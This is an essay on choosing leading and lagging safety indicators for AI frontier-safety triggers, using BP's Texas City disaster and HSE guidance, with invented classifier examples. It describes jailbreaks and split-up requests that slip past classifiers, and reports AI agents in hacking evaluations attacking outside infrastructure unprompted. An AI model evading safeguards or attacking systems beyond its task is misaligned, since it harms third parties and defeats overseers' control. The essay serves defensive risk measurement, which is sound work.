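# Leading and Lagging Safety Indicators for AI Triggers

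## What indicators and AI triggers are

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger protections once a model becomes dangerous enough. To decide when that has happened, they usually use a trigger, a rule that requires a specified response once a chosen variable crosses a set level. The variable could be a model's score on a hacking test, or the number of accounts the company closed last quarter because their owners were using the model to commit crimes. Both numbers relate to the same danger, but a company can have the test score before it releases the model, and the number of closed accounts only after people have started to misuse it.

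Safety engineers in older industries use the term "indicator" for a quantity that an organisation tracks over time to gauge how well it controls a danger. A refinery might count its overdue valve inspections or its leaks. AI developers have adopted some of this vocabulary, but their triggers depend mostly on what a model can do. It is an open question how much weight they should also give to the record of actual misuse and accidents.

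### The if-then form

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard here is any measure for preventing or limiting harm from a model, such as a classifier that screens conversations for misuse, checks on account holders, or limits on who gets access.

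*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the logic as a pair of measurements, one that indicates the level of risk and one that indicates how well the protections work. If the risk measurement reaches its threshold, the protection measurement must also reach its own. A company that cannot meet the protection threshold should pause development or deployment until it can.

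OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a rule of this form for cyberattacks. The variable is a model's hacking ability. A model reaches the higher of two thresholds, Critical, if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human help for many of the well-protected systems that society depends on. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. At the lower threshold, High, the framework calls for safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI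 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it applied these thresholds to a new model that September.

The trigger's variable and response are both written down, but applying the rule takes a good deal of human judgement. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, using scores set in advance that suggest a threshold may be near. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower and more expensive work, such as expert attempts to draw out the dangerous ability or studies by outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

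Other frameworks are less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of dangers with a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", but the company writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The policy's first version was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it tied each capability level to required protections and to a pause if Anthropic could not put them in place in time. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds across the industry often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An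 auditor cannot check whether a variable has crossed a threshold without a defined way to measure both.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, and allows developers to add other suitable metrics. A count of real incidents could therefore supplement a capability threshold but not replace it. California's SB 53 similarly calls for large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

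### Four kinds of evidence

Several things have to happen before a model's ability harms anyone. Someone with bad intentions has to get access to the model and ask for help, the safeguards have to fail to stop the request, and the person has to act on what the model supplied. Even then, the attempt may fail because of another defence or luck. Evidence for a trigger can come from any point in this sequence.

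Capability tests come first. They estimate what a model could do for an attacker without its safeguards, so OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. Ideally, these tests measure uplift, which is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of causing harm. A model may score well on a quiz by reciting facts anyone could find in a library, yet provide no uplift.

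Tests of safeguards belong to the next step. Testers attack the safeguards, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse), and record how often the attacks succeed. A company can run these tests before release too, and repeat them afterwards.

A near miss is an event in real use that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a remaining safeguard or luck. Incidents are at the far end of the path. They are events in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, though some laws define the word differently. In a misuse takedown, a developer removes accounts that it has found using its models for harm, and it often describes the case in a public threat report. Takedowns have no fixed place on the path, because a developer may remove an account after its owner has stolen someone's savings, or before the owner has used any of the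 model's output outside the chat. A count of takedowns therefore mixes incidents with near misses, and probably with some attempts that would have failed anyway.

### What can be measured and what matters

A little arithmetic shows why no single kind of evidence is enough. Suppose that *N* people try to use a model for some kind of attack in a year, that the safeguards fail to stop a fraction *f* of them, and that access to the model raises the chance of success by *u* for each person who gets through. The expected number of additional attacks is then

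*N* × *f* × *u*.

With 1,000 people trying, a failure rate of 10% and an uplift of two percentage points, the model adds two attacks a year. With 10,000 people trying it adds twenty, although every test result from before release would be the same. Capability tests inform *u* and safeguard tests inform *f*. Neither gives *N*, or the damage that each attack would do. (Real attackers also differ from one another, and the skilled ones may both slip past safeguards more often and gain more from the model, so a product of averages can come out too low.)

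The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks that companies had largely used capability thresholds "as a proxy for risk". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that older safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability test measures neither directly, and it may also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

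Incident data track actual harm much more closely because they reflect nearly all the factors that produce it, including the number of attackers and their persistence. But the data arrive late, so a trigger that waits for incidents accepts some exposure by design. Exposure is the period in which people can be harmed by a danger that safeguards do not yet cover. Incident counts are also incomplete, and they miss some kinds of incident more than others, a distortion known as detection bias. For example, a crude fraud that annoys thousands of people is more likely to come to light than a quiet theft of trade secrets. Even when an attack is discovered, it may be hard to attribute to one model, or to any model, since some attackers would have succeeded without help.

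The most severe AI risks have no incident record. OpenAI reserves its main thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only for outcomes that nobody could cause without advanced AI. It calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but says significant safeguards may also be needed for harms that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues argue more broadly that aviation and nuclear power improved step by step by learning from accidents, and that this method may fail where a first accident could be irreversible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, however, argues that small-scale biological or cyber misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse occurs, at least where the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. If that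 is right, incident data would come too late for the first victims but in time to prevent a catastrophe. This prediction need not hold equally for fraud and for pandemics.

### One danger followed from test to harm

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, can serve as an example. One danger is that a criminal could get the model to write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a web browser, then use it to break into other people's computers.

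The capability evidence came first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical ability, and its *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, confirmed it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a web page file, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. This is about as direct as a capability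 test can be for this danger, but it doesn't measure how many criminals will attempt such attacks.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. A high refusal rate can make a safeguard look more effective than it is, because attackers may be able to try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a persistent user would get past the refusals about six times in ten. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI also has classifiers that monitor for misuse and staff who look for abusive accounts and disrupt them.

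These results led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It then judged them sufficient and kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Acting early had a drawback. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to close security holes.

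The other two kinds of evidence can only come from use, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose a user finds a wording that gets past Astra's refusals and obtains a working browser exploit. The classifiers miss it, but an investigator reviewing logs spots the conversation the next morning and closes the account before the user has attacked anyone. This is both a near miss and a takedown. OpenAI now knows that a real person wanted such an exploit and got through two layers of protection, which no test could have shown. If the investigator had missed it too, and the victim had happened to install an update that closed the flaw, the event would still have been a near miss, but no one would have known.

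Suppose another user goes unnoticed and breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital finds the intrusion weeks later. The malicious code may not show which model wrote it, and the attacker may have used a rival company's model for half the work. If someone matches the attack to OpenAI's logs, OpenAI can count it as an incident. By then, the exposure has lasted since the model's release, and it continues as long as the same wording still works for others.

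A real incident of a different type occurred that summer. AI agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No criminal had asked them to, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks afterwards. It also turned this event from the far end of the path into a test it could run before the next release, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem it had been given. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

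### Leading and lagging

Safety specialists classify indicators by their timing relative to a failure. A leading indicator is measured before harm occurs, through routine checks or tests of a safeguard. A lagging indicator measures safeguard failures or harms revealed by events in real use. Astra's refusal rate is a leading indicator, and a count of break-ins is a lagging one. Capability tests fit this scheme badly because they measure the size of the danger, not how well anyone controls it, though people still often call them leading because they come early.

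Usage varies even among developers. OpenAI applies both terms to capability in its threshold for AI that improves itself. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Near misses are hard to classify under any definition. The user whose account the investigator closed had harmed nobody, which makes the event look like an early warning, but safeguards had already failed in real use. Since the years after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, safety researchers have disputed where the line between leading and lagging indicators falls and whether it matters.

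## What Texas City taught about measuring danger

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours and let none out. The control room's level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and gave a misleading reading as the liquid heated up, so the operators did not realise that all 52 metres were filling. Liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, forced open three safety valves and poured into a disposal drum from the 1950s, whose stack was open to the air. It came out of the stack like a geyser and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021), in *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems*, reconstruct this sequence from the investigators' reports. The accident killed 15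 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). (The CSB, or Chemical Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.)

BP's managers had also been relying on a poor gauge. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that they had judged the safety of their US refineries mainly by how often workers got hurt. Texas City's rate of recordable injuries, the ones that US employers must log, was a third of the industry average, as Andrew Hopkins (2009) recounts in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. Three workers died at the site in 2004, two of them in accidents with the refining process, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths, and BP paid the whole workforce a bonus for improving that rate.

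Refineries also count "losses of containment", which are escapes of oil, gas or other material from the pipes and tanks that should hold it. At Texas City these rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, an increase of 52% in two years. BP therefore had a measure directly related to the risk of an explosion, but the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that BP did not systematically use such information to improve.

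### Personal safety and process safety

Safety engineers distinguish between personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls, vehicle accidents and electric shocks, and process safety, which concerns escapes of toxic or flammable material and the fires and explosions that may follow. Personal safety hazards cause most workplace injuries, so an injury rate mostly reflects how well a company manages things like ladders and forklifts. A refinery can improve that rate for years while its pressure vessels corrode. Hopkins observes that nobody in aviation would use an airline's staff injury rate to judge whether its planes will crash, since the two clearly have little to do with each other.

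Other companies had made the same mistake before BP, and BP repeated it after Texas City. In 1998 an explosion killed two workers at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work. In April 2010 managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without such an injury. During the visit, the well blew out and killed eleven people.

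After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP acknowledged to the British regulator that injury rates could give "a false sense of security". In 2003 its safety staff told a committee of the board that they would start monitoring losses of containment and overdue inspections. The Baker panel found that their annual report to the committee the next year contained neither figure. Managers also appear to have combined the numbers from different refineries as they passed them up the company, which made it harder for executives to see a trend at any one site.

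### The Baker panel and Hopkins

The Baker panel concluded that BP needed more leading indicators. It reasoned that major process accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so a company can learn little about the next one by counting previous ones. Lagging indicators also prompt corrections only after something has gone wrong. The panel therefore wanted companies to inspect and test their equipment routinely and to track measures such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. It recommended using both types of indicator and conceded that leading indicators do not predict perfectly, since a valve can fail the week after it passes a test. But it called relying exclusively or mainly on lagging indicators "ill-advised" and blamed such reliance for BP's failure to notice that its refineries were deteriorating.

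Hopkins thinks this diagnosis confuses the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the distinction between personal and process safety. An injury rate is a lagging indicator, but BP's error was to choose a measure of personal safety. BP would have known no more about the distillation tower if it had switched to a leading indicator of personal safety, such as whether handrail audits were done on time. It should have watched its losses of containment, which are also lagging because they are failures in real use. Hopkins points out that the panel itself asked BP to adopt a composite count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging measures.

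He doubts that the labels are worth much. The panel itself used "lagging" variously to mean harm, failure of any sort, and information that arrives after the fact, and the companies he had studied chose their measures without caring which label applied. He cares whether a measure shows how well the controls against a major accident are working.

Hopkins and the panel both wanted BP to count leaks and check its equipment. They disagree only about what to do when a company has a good count of real failures. Hopkins would give that count priority, while the panel would worry that it comes too late. Hopkins's position is stronger for Texas City, where the leak count was rising at least a year before the explosion. It would be weaker at a plant where the first serious leak is also the disaster.

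### Enough events to speak of a rate

Hopkins judges an indicator by frequency rather than timing, asking whether enough events occur in the period of interest to give a meaningful rate. If they do, a company can chart the rate and see whether it is getting safer. If years can pass without an event, neither a clean record nor one accident is informative.

If events happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, a yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, which is about 20 for Texas City's leaks in 2002. The count rose by 208 over the next two years, more than six times the typical chance difference between two such counts, so either the refinery was leaking more or its staff had become better at reporting leaks. A site needs about 40 events in the first year and 60 in the second for a 50% rise to stand out from chance by the usual standard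 of two standard deviations.

Major explosions are far too rare for that. Suppose a refinery has one every ten years on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without one, and if neglect doubles the danger, the chance is still about 82%. A year without an explosion is therefore almost no evidence that the danger hasn't doubled.

Whether a measure passes the test depends on the scale at which it is used. A regulator can track deaths across a national industry and try to reduce them, but a single plant may go decades without a death and must count something more common. Losses of containment were frequent enough at Texas City, but they would not have been at every refinery. BP's refinery in Carson, California, had 17 in 2005, while its small refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99. Carson's managers would have had to combine several years of data or count a more frequent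 event.

More frequent events usually lie further from the harm. A company with too few leaks to measure a trend can count the alarms that fail in use, then the alarms that fail in testing, then the tests that its staff did late. Hopkins advises moving up this chain "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences", because each step away from the accident adds an assumption about what causes it. His example is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the industry responded with more safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer.

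A single unusual event may still deserve a response, even if no one could chart it. Before the Longford explosion, Esso failed to treat abnormally cold equipment at the plant as a warning. Hopkins wants companies to look for such events and act on them, but he treats this as separate from choosing performance indicators.

### Whether the indicators predict accidents

The panel's advice and Hopkins's both assume that smaller events share causes with disasters. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) makes this explicit, suggesting that if minor incidents become more frequent, a more serious one may be imminent. There is less evidence for this assumption than the popularity of safety indicators would suggest, and much of it concerns the measure that is now widely distrusted.

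Accident investigators have a long list of plants that had low injury rates before terrible accidents. At a CSB public hearing in 2012, one investigator described a Phillips chemical plant that had operated for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. A refinery in Anacortes, Washington, was due to receive a trade association's safety award, based on injury rates, when a heat exchanger burst in 2010 and killed seven people. These cases prove that a plant with a low injury rate can still have a major accident, but they can't show whether a low rate makes one less likely, because the CSB investigates plants that have had accidents and not the thousands that haven't.

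*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by including accident-free plants. Isadore Rosenthal, a co-author, also sat on the Baker panel. The study matched two federal databases for 1996 to 2000, one of workplace injuries and illnesses and the other of accidents at sites that store dangerous chemicals, yielding 1,086 facilities. It recorded whether each site had had an accident that injured anyone, and whether it had had one that caused deaths, evacuations, sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

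A more dangerous plant may also have more automation and so fewer workers to injure, which could have distorted a simple comparison. The researchers therefore controlled for the hazard on site. They measured it by adding up log₂(*Q*/*T*) over all the chemicals at a plant, where *Q* is the largest quantity of a chemical in stock and *T* is the quantity at which federal rules begin to apply. Each doubling of a stock therefore added one point. They found "only weak evidence" that good everyday safety goes with fewer major accidents. This doesn't prove that there is no link, especially since major accidents are so rare, but a large sample gave little support to the figure BP had relied on.

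Surveys of workers have done better at predicting injuries. Elliott and colleagues cite a questionnaire about safety management whose scores at 12 facilities of one company correlated strongly with average injury rates over three years, though that doesn't show that it predicts explosions. It also isn't always clear which causes which, because an accident may change how workers judge their employer. For this reason, Payne et al. (2010) argue in *Leading and lagging* that safety climate, or workers' perceptions of what their organisation expects about safety, should be both a leading and a lagging indicator of process incidents. To separate the two, researchers have to measure attitudes first and incidents later. But the most common design in studies of climate and injuries measures both at the same time, according to a review that Payne et al. (2023) cite in *Extending the empirical evidence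 for process safety climate*.

The Baker panel's own data offer a small check on its favourite leading indicator. They cover the same refinery in the same years as the leak count:

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections, all types | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Overdue: pressure vessels | not available | 548 | 696 |
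| Overdue: storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| Overdue: safety valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |

An executive who looked only at the total backlog would have seen a 15% improvement over two years in which leaks rose by half. Within that total, the backlog for safety valves shrank while the one for tanks grew sharply. Three years of data from one site, with incomplete categories for 2002, can't establish a general pattern, but they do show that a leading indicator can improve while the plant gets worse. By the end of 2005, after the explosion had drawn attention to the plant, the backlog had fallen by 93%, to 133. A company can evidently reduce such a number very quickly when it wants to, so the drop doesn't show that the danger also fell by 93%.

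Comparisons between sites were no more reliable. Toledo counted each overdue measurement point on its pipes, while Carson counted whole piping systems, and one system may have thousands of points. The refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel questioned the figures because its consultants had found so many defects in the refinery's inspection programme.

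Schmitz and colleagues tried a more direct approach, scoring Texas City on a barrier-based indicator they had designed for a fertiliser company. The refinery had six barriers between the restart of the tower and the release of liquid, including the level gauge, the written start-up procedure and several alarms. If each worked as intended, it would cut the risk tenfold, and all six together would cut it a millionfold. The team judged that the barriers as built could have cut it between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. The indicator uses a logarithmic scale, so this counts as two or three powers of ten out of six, a score of 33% to 50%. Measured against modern practice, the score was 29% to 50%, while the operator on duty would have assumed 100%. The scale makes the shortfall look mild. A score of 50% means a thousandth of the intended protection, and even that score counts the start-up procedure,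 which the crew did not follow.

The paper concludes that BP could have foreseen the accident. Its scores identify real weaknesses, but they are based on investigation reports written after the explosion, when everyone knew where to look. The paper also scored only a refinery that exploded. If dozens of other refineries had equally poor barriers and never had a disaster, a low score would still be a good reason to make repairs, but it would not reliably predict a disaster.

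A convincing test would need to compare leaks with later disasters at many plants over years, which is difficult even with pooled data because disasters are rare. After Texas City, the industry agreed on common definitions for process safety events in a standard called API RP 754. AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, publishes the resulting counts. It cautions that year-to-year changes in rare events are not statistically significant and recommends looking at longer periods, especially for individual companies.

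The case against using injury rates to measure danger is therefore better supported than the case for any particular replacement. Reducing leaks is sensible because a vapour cloud cannot explode unless vapour has escaped, but that doesn't establish that a refinery with 600 leaks is one and a half times as likely to explode as one with 400.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could easily repeat BP's mistake by reporting one total for all misuse. Suppose it closes 100,000 accounts a year for spam and 30 for trying to build hacking tools. If the spam cases then fall by 10% and the hacking cases double, the total still falls by almost 10%. Spam dominates this total as slips and trips dominated BP's injury rate. For a trigger about cyberattacks, the developer has to count events related to cyberattacks separately, whether the indicator is leading or lagging.

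Hopkins's test also applies to AI indicators, and many will fail it at first. A developer with 30 cases a year could not distinguish a 50% rise from chance. If ten such developers pooled their cases, the same rise would be clear. But the pooled figure would not show which developer's safeguards were failing, so it would suit a rule that binds all ten better than one that binds a single company.

Another problem at Texas City was that the leak count rose for two years and no rule required anyone to act on it. A trigger is well suited to solving this problem. For example, a rule requiring an outside inspection after a 25% rise would have come close to applying in 2003 and would have applied in 2004.

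Other parts of the method depend on features of a refinery that AI lacks. Unlike oil in a refinery, people who misuse a model look for ways past the safeguards and learn from the fixes a company makes. When the number of detected attempts falls, the safeguards may have improved, the attackers may have moved to a rival's model, or they may have learned to hide. Attackers also share what works, and one successful jailbreak posted on a forum can produce hundreds of cases in a week. The events are therefore not independent, so the square-root rule will understate how much the count fluctuates by chance.

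AI models also change much faster than refineries. Texas City's three annual counts describe largely the same plant, with a disposal drum half a century old. OpenAI's Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than the model before it, but was also far better at hacking. A yearly count covering both would mix models that fail at different rates and do different amounts of damage per failure. A developer may also replace a model before gathering 40 cases on it. But fast change also means that late evidence can lead to a quick repair. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a classifier for every user at once, while BP would have had to rebuild part of a refinery.

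The largest gap is in evidence about the worst cases. By 2005 the chemical industry had decades of disasters to learn from, including Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976, and investigators could trace the small failures that came before them. AI developers have no pandemic started with a model's help to study in this way. A developer can count users who ask for dangerous help with pathogens, but it has no record from which to estimate how many would have gone on to do harm. Even Elliott and colleagues, who had real accidents to study, found little to connect small events with large ones.

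Hopkins advises tracking the events closest to the harm that still happen often enough to count, so different dangers will need different indicators. For fraud, a developer may be able to count victims. For the browser exploits described earlier, it will probably have to count near misses and safeguard failures. For engineered pandemics, there may be no event that is both frequent enough to count and close enough to the harm to be a reliable guide, in which case a trigger would have to depend on tests of the model and its safeguards.

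## Pairing a leading and a lagging indicator for each safeguard

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254) in 2006, the year after the Texas City explosion. The guide explains how to choose indicators for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. It came after the investigation of BP's accidents at Grangemouth, and the UK chemical industry's trade association helped produce it. Companies don't have to follow the guide, but inspectors may cite it as good practice.

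Its main idea is "dual assurance". A company lists its risk control systems, such as equipment inspections or permits for hazardous work, each of which guards against a particular danger. For each critical control, it sets a leading indicator to check that people are doing the essential tasks properly, and a lagging indicator to show when the control has failed to achieve its purpose. HSE reasons that major accidents tend to happen when several controls fail at the same time. If every control has its own pair of indicators, managers can see which one has weakened while the others still hold, which managers at Texas City could not see from their leak count.

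### The six steps

1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve the senior managers who will use the results.
2. Decide which sites or activities to cover, and describe what could go wrong there and why.
3. Identify the controls that prevent each kind of accident, state what each should achieve, and choose a lagging indicator that shows when it hasn't.
4. Work out which parts of each control are critical, choose leading indicators for them and set tolerances.
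5. Collect the data and present each pair together.
6. Review the results regularly, and every few years review the indicators too.

A company chooses the lagging indicator before the leading one because it has to know what success looks like to tell which tasks matter.

A tolerance is how far a leading indicator can slip before senior managers need to know. For overdue maintenance, it could be zero, or the company could accept some delay. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, not the person responsible for the work. Lagging indicators have no tolerance, and the company should investigate every failure.

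HSE's worked example is a storage site with 160 tanks for liquids such as petrol, acetone and sulphuric acid. One of its controls is the instruments and alarms that should warn operators when conditions become unsafe. The lagging indicator is the number of critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, "either in use or during testing". The main leading indicator is the percentage of scheduled tests that staff complete on time. HSE considered counting overfilled tanks as the lagging indicator, but the broader count also includes alarms that fail when no tank overflows. For another control, HSE rejected a count of fires started by faulty electrical equipment because such fires should be too rare for the count to be of much use.

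### Three types of indicator

Hopkins, who doubts that the leading and lagging labels matter much, sorted HSE's examples into three types in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. Type A measures safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests done on schedule. Type B measures the failures that this activity uncovers, such as the share of alarms that fail a test. Type C measures failures in use, such as the number of alarms that don't sound when a tank overfills. A site that tests every alarm on time and finds many broken does well on A but badly on B.

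Hopkins found that HSE was inconsistent about type B. HSE's formal definition makes test failures a leading indicator, but its alarm example adds them to failures in use and calls the total lagging. With a combined count, a site that doubles its testing will probably find more broken alarms, so the lagging indicator will get worse even though the site is getting safer. It is better to count the two separately. Types A and B both come from routine checks, so they are leading indicators, and type C is lagging.

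Type C covers counts of real failures, which Hopkins prefers when the failures are frequent enough. He is most wary of type A, because a manager who has to train more people can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas under-reporting equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

### A classifier for biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released Fable, the general-use version, with extra biological safeguards. Suppose another developer is in the same position and relies on a classifier that reads each conversation and blocks help with biological weapons. All figures for this developer are invented.

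The first step is to decide who is responsible. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed what developers' frameworks and the law disclose about the control of AI agents inside a company. Public documents described enforcement tools such as access controls but did not specify who writes the policies those tools enforce, though the companies may well have such people. An auditor should ask for the names of the engineer who runs the classifier and the executive who sets its tolerances.

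**Step 2** is to describe what could go wrong. Here, a person who wants to make a weapon gets substantial help from the model. The immediate cause could be a jailbreak that the classifier doesn't recognise, a request split into innocent-looking parts, or a product that engineers never connected to the classifier.

**Step 3** sets the outcome, that no user gets such help, and the lagging indicator, the number of harmful answers later found in real traffic. HSE suggests asking of any outcome, "would you know when this had happened?" Unlike an overfilled tank, a harmful answer goes unnoticed among millions of ordinary ones until someone looks for it, so the developer has to specify how thoroughly to search. Each quarter, reviewers check 100,000 randomly chosen biology conversations with slower, more thorough tools than the live classifier. They count any harmful answer as a failure in use, even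 if the user did nothing with it.

The amount of searching can change the count a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases where its models broke into outsiders' computer systems during hacking tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. The company later found a fourth, from January, among transcripts the scan had missed, which raised the total by a third. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

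**Step 4** adds the leading indicators. The developer plans 420 test attacks a quarter. The type A indicator is the share of these attacks that it completes, with a minimum tolerance of 95%. The type B indicator is the share of completed attacks that get past the classifier, with a maximum tolerance of 1%. The developer could meet the type B tolerance by blocking every question about biology, so it should also record how many harmless questions it blocks. Anthropic faced this trade-off with Fable's cybersecurity classifiers and chose a wider safety margin, accepting that they would block some legitimate work.

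**Step 5** puts the results on a single page:

| Indicator (invented figures) | Type | Tolerance | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned test attacks completed | A | at least 95% | 400 of 420 (95%) | 420 of 420 (100%) |
| Test attacks that got through | B | at most 1% | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 2 of 420 (0.5%) |
| Harmful answers found in 100,000 real conversations | C | investigate each one | 0 | 3 |

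The review in **Step 6** has to happen far more often than every few years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, so the developer should review its indicators whenever it changes the model or the classifier.

In the first quarter the classifier exceeded its tolerance for test attacks. If its true failure rate were exactly 1%, six or more of 400 attacks would still get through about 21% of the time, so the result could be bad luck. That risk of a false alarm is acceptable when exceeding the tolerance only alerts managers, but the result would be weak grounds for withdrawing a product. Showing that the classifier is good enough is harder, because the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% only if all 400 attacks failed.

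The total also hides the fact that all six successful attacks were long conversations that split the request into parts. The classifier failed against 15% of the 40 attacks of this kind and none of the other 360. The developer had planned 60 of these long attacks, but staff skipped 20 because they take the most time. Staff skipped no other tests, yet type A was within its tolerance. HSE suggests that a company with several plants could mark a whole site red if any plant on it is red. A developer could apply the same rule to methods of attack.

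### When the two indicators disagree

In the first quarter, the tests went badly but reviewers found nothing wrong in real traffic. According to HSE, this pattern probably means the leading indicator is too far removed from the control that matters. For example, a site might track how many people finish induction training when its safety depends on their skill at a particular task. The remedy is to measure something closer to the outcome.

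For biological weapons this would often be the wrong conclusion, because a clean field result is weak evidence. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon and that the classifier has a 5% chance of missing each one. There is still a 36% chance that it stops all 20, so the year could be clean even if reviewers catch every failure. A clean result is even more likely if reviewers read only a sample, because they will miss some failures.

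The developer should first check whether its reviewers would recognise a successful attack. It can plant copies of the six successful test conversations in the review sample and see how many they find. It should then look for signs that real users have tried the same method. If users have tried it and another safeguard, such as a check on new accounts, stopped them, the test result overstates the danger. In the meantime, the developer should repair the classifier, since there is a known way past it.

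The second quarter has the opposite pattern, with good tests and bad field results. HSE would conclude that the control is probably ineffective, if the leading indicators are closely linked to it. Before redesigning the classifier, the developer should check whether the three conversations took place before the latest repair. It should also check whether reviewers have better tools than last quarter or more people are attempting attacks, since either would raise the count even if the classifier hasn't changed.

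The most useful check is to run the three conversations through the classifier again. Suppose it blocks two of them. The classifier can recognise these requests, so the fault must lie in the live product, and engineers find that they never connected the classifier to a new phone app. More test attacks would not have revealed this, so the developer needs another type A indicator, the share of its products on which staff have confirmed that the classifier is running. The third conversation gets through again because it uses a method the testers had not thought of, so they add that method to next quarter's attacks.

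Anthropic's four break-ins were partly a failure of the first kind. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Testing the same models in a properly sealed environment would not have exposed the faulty connection.

### Reading published test results

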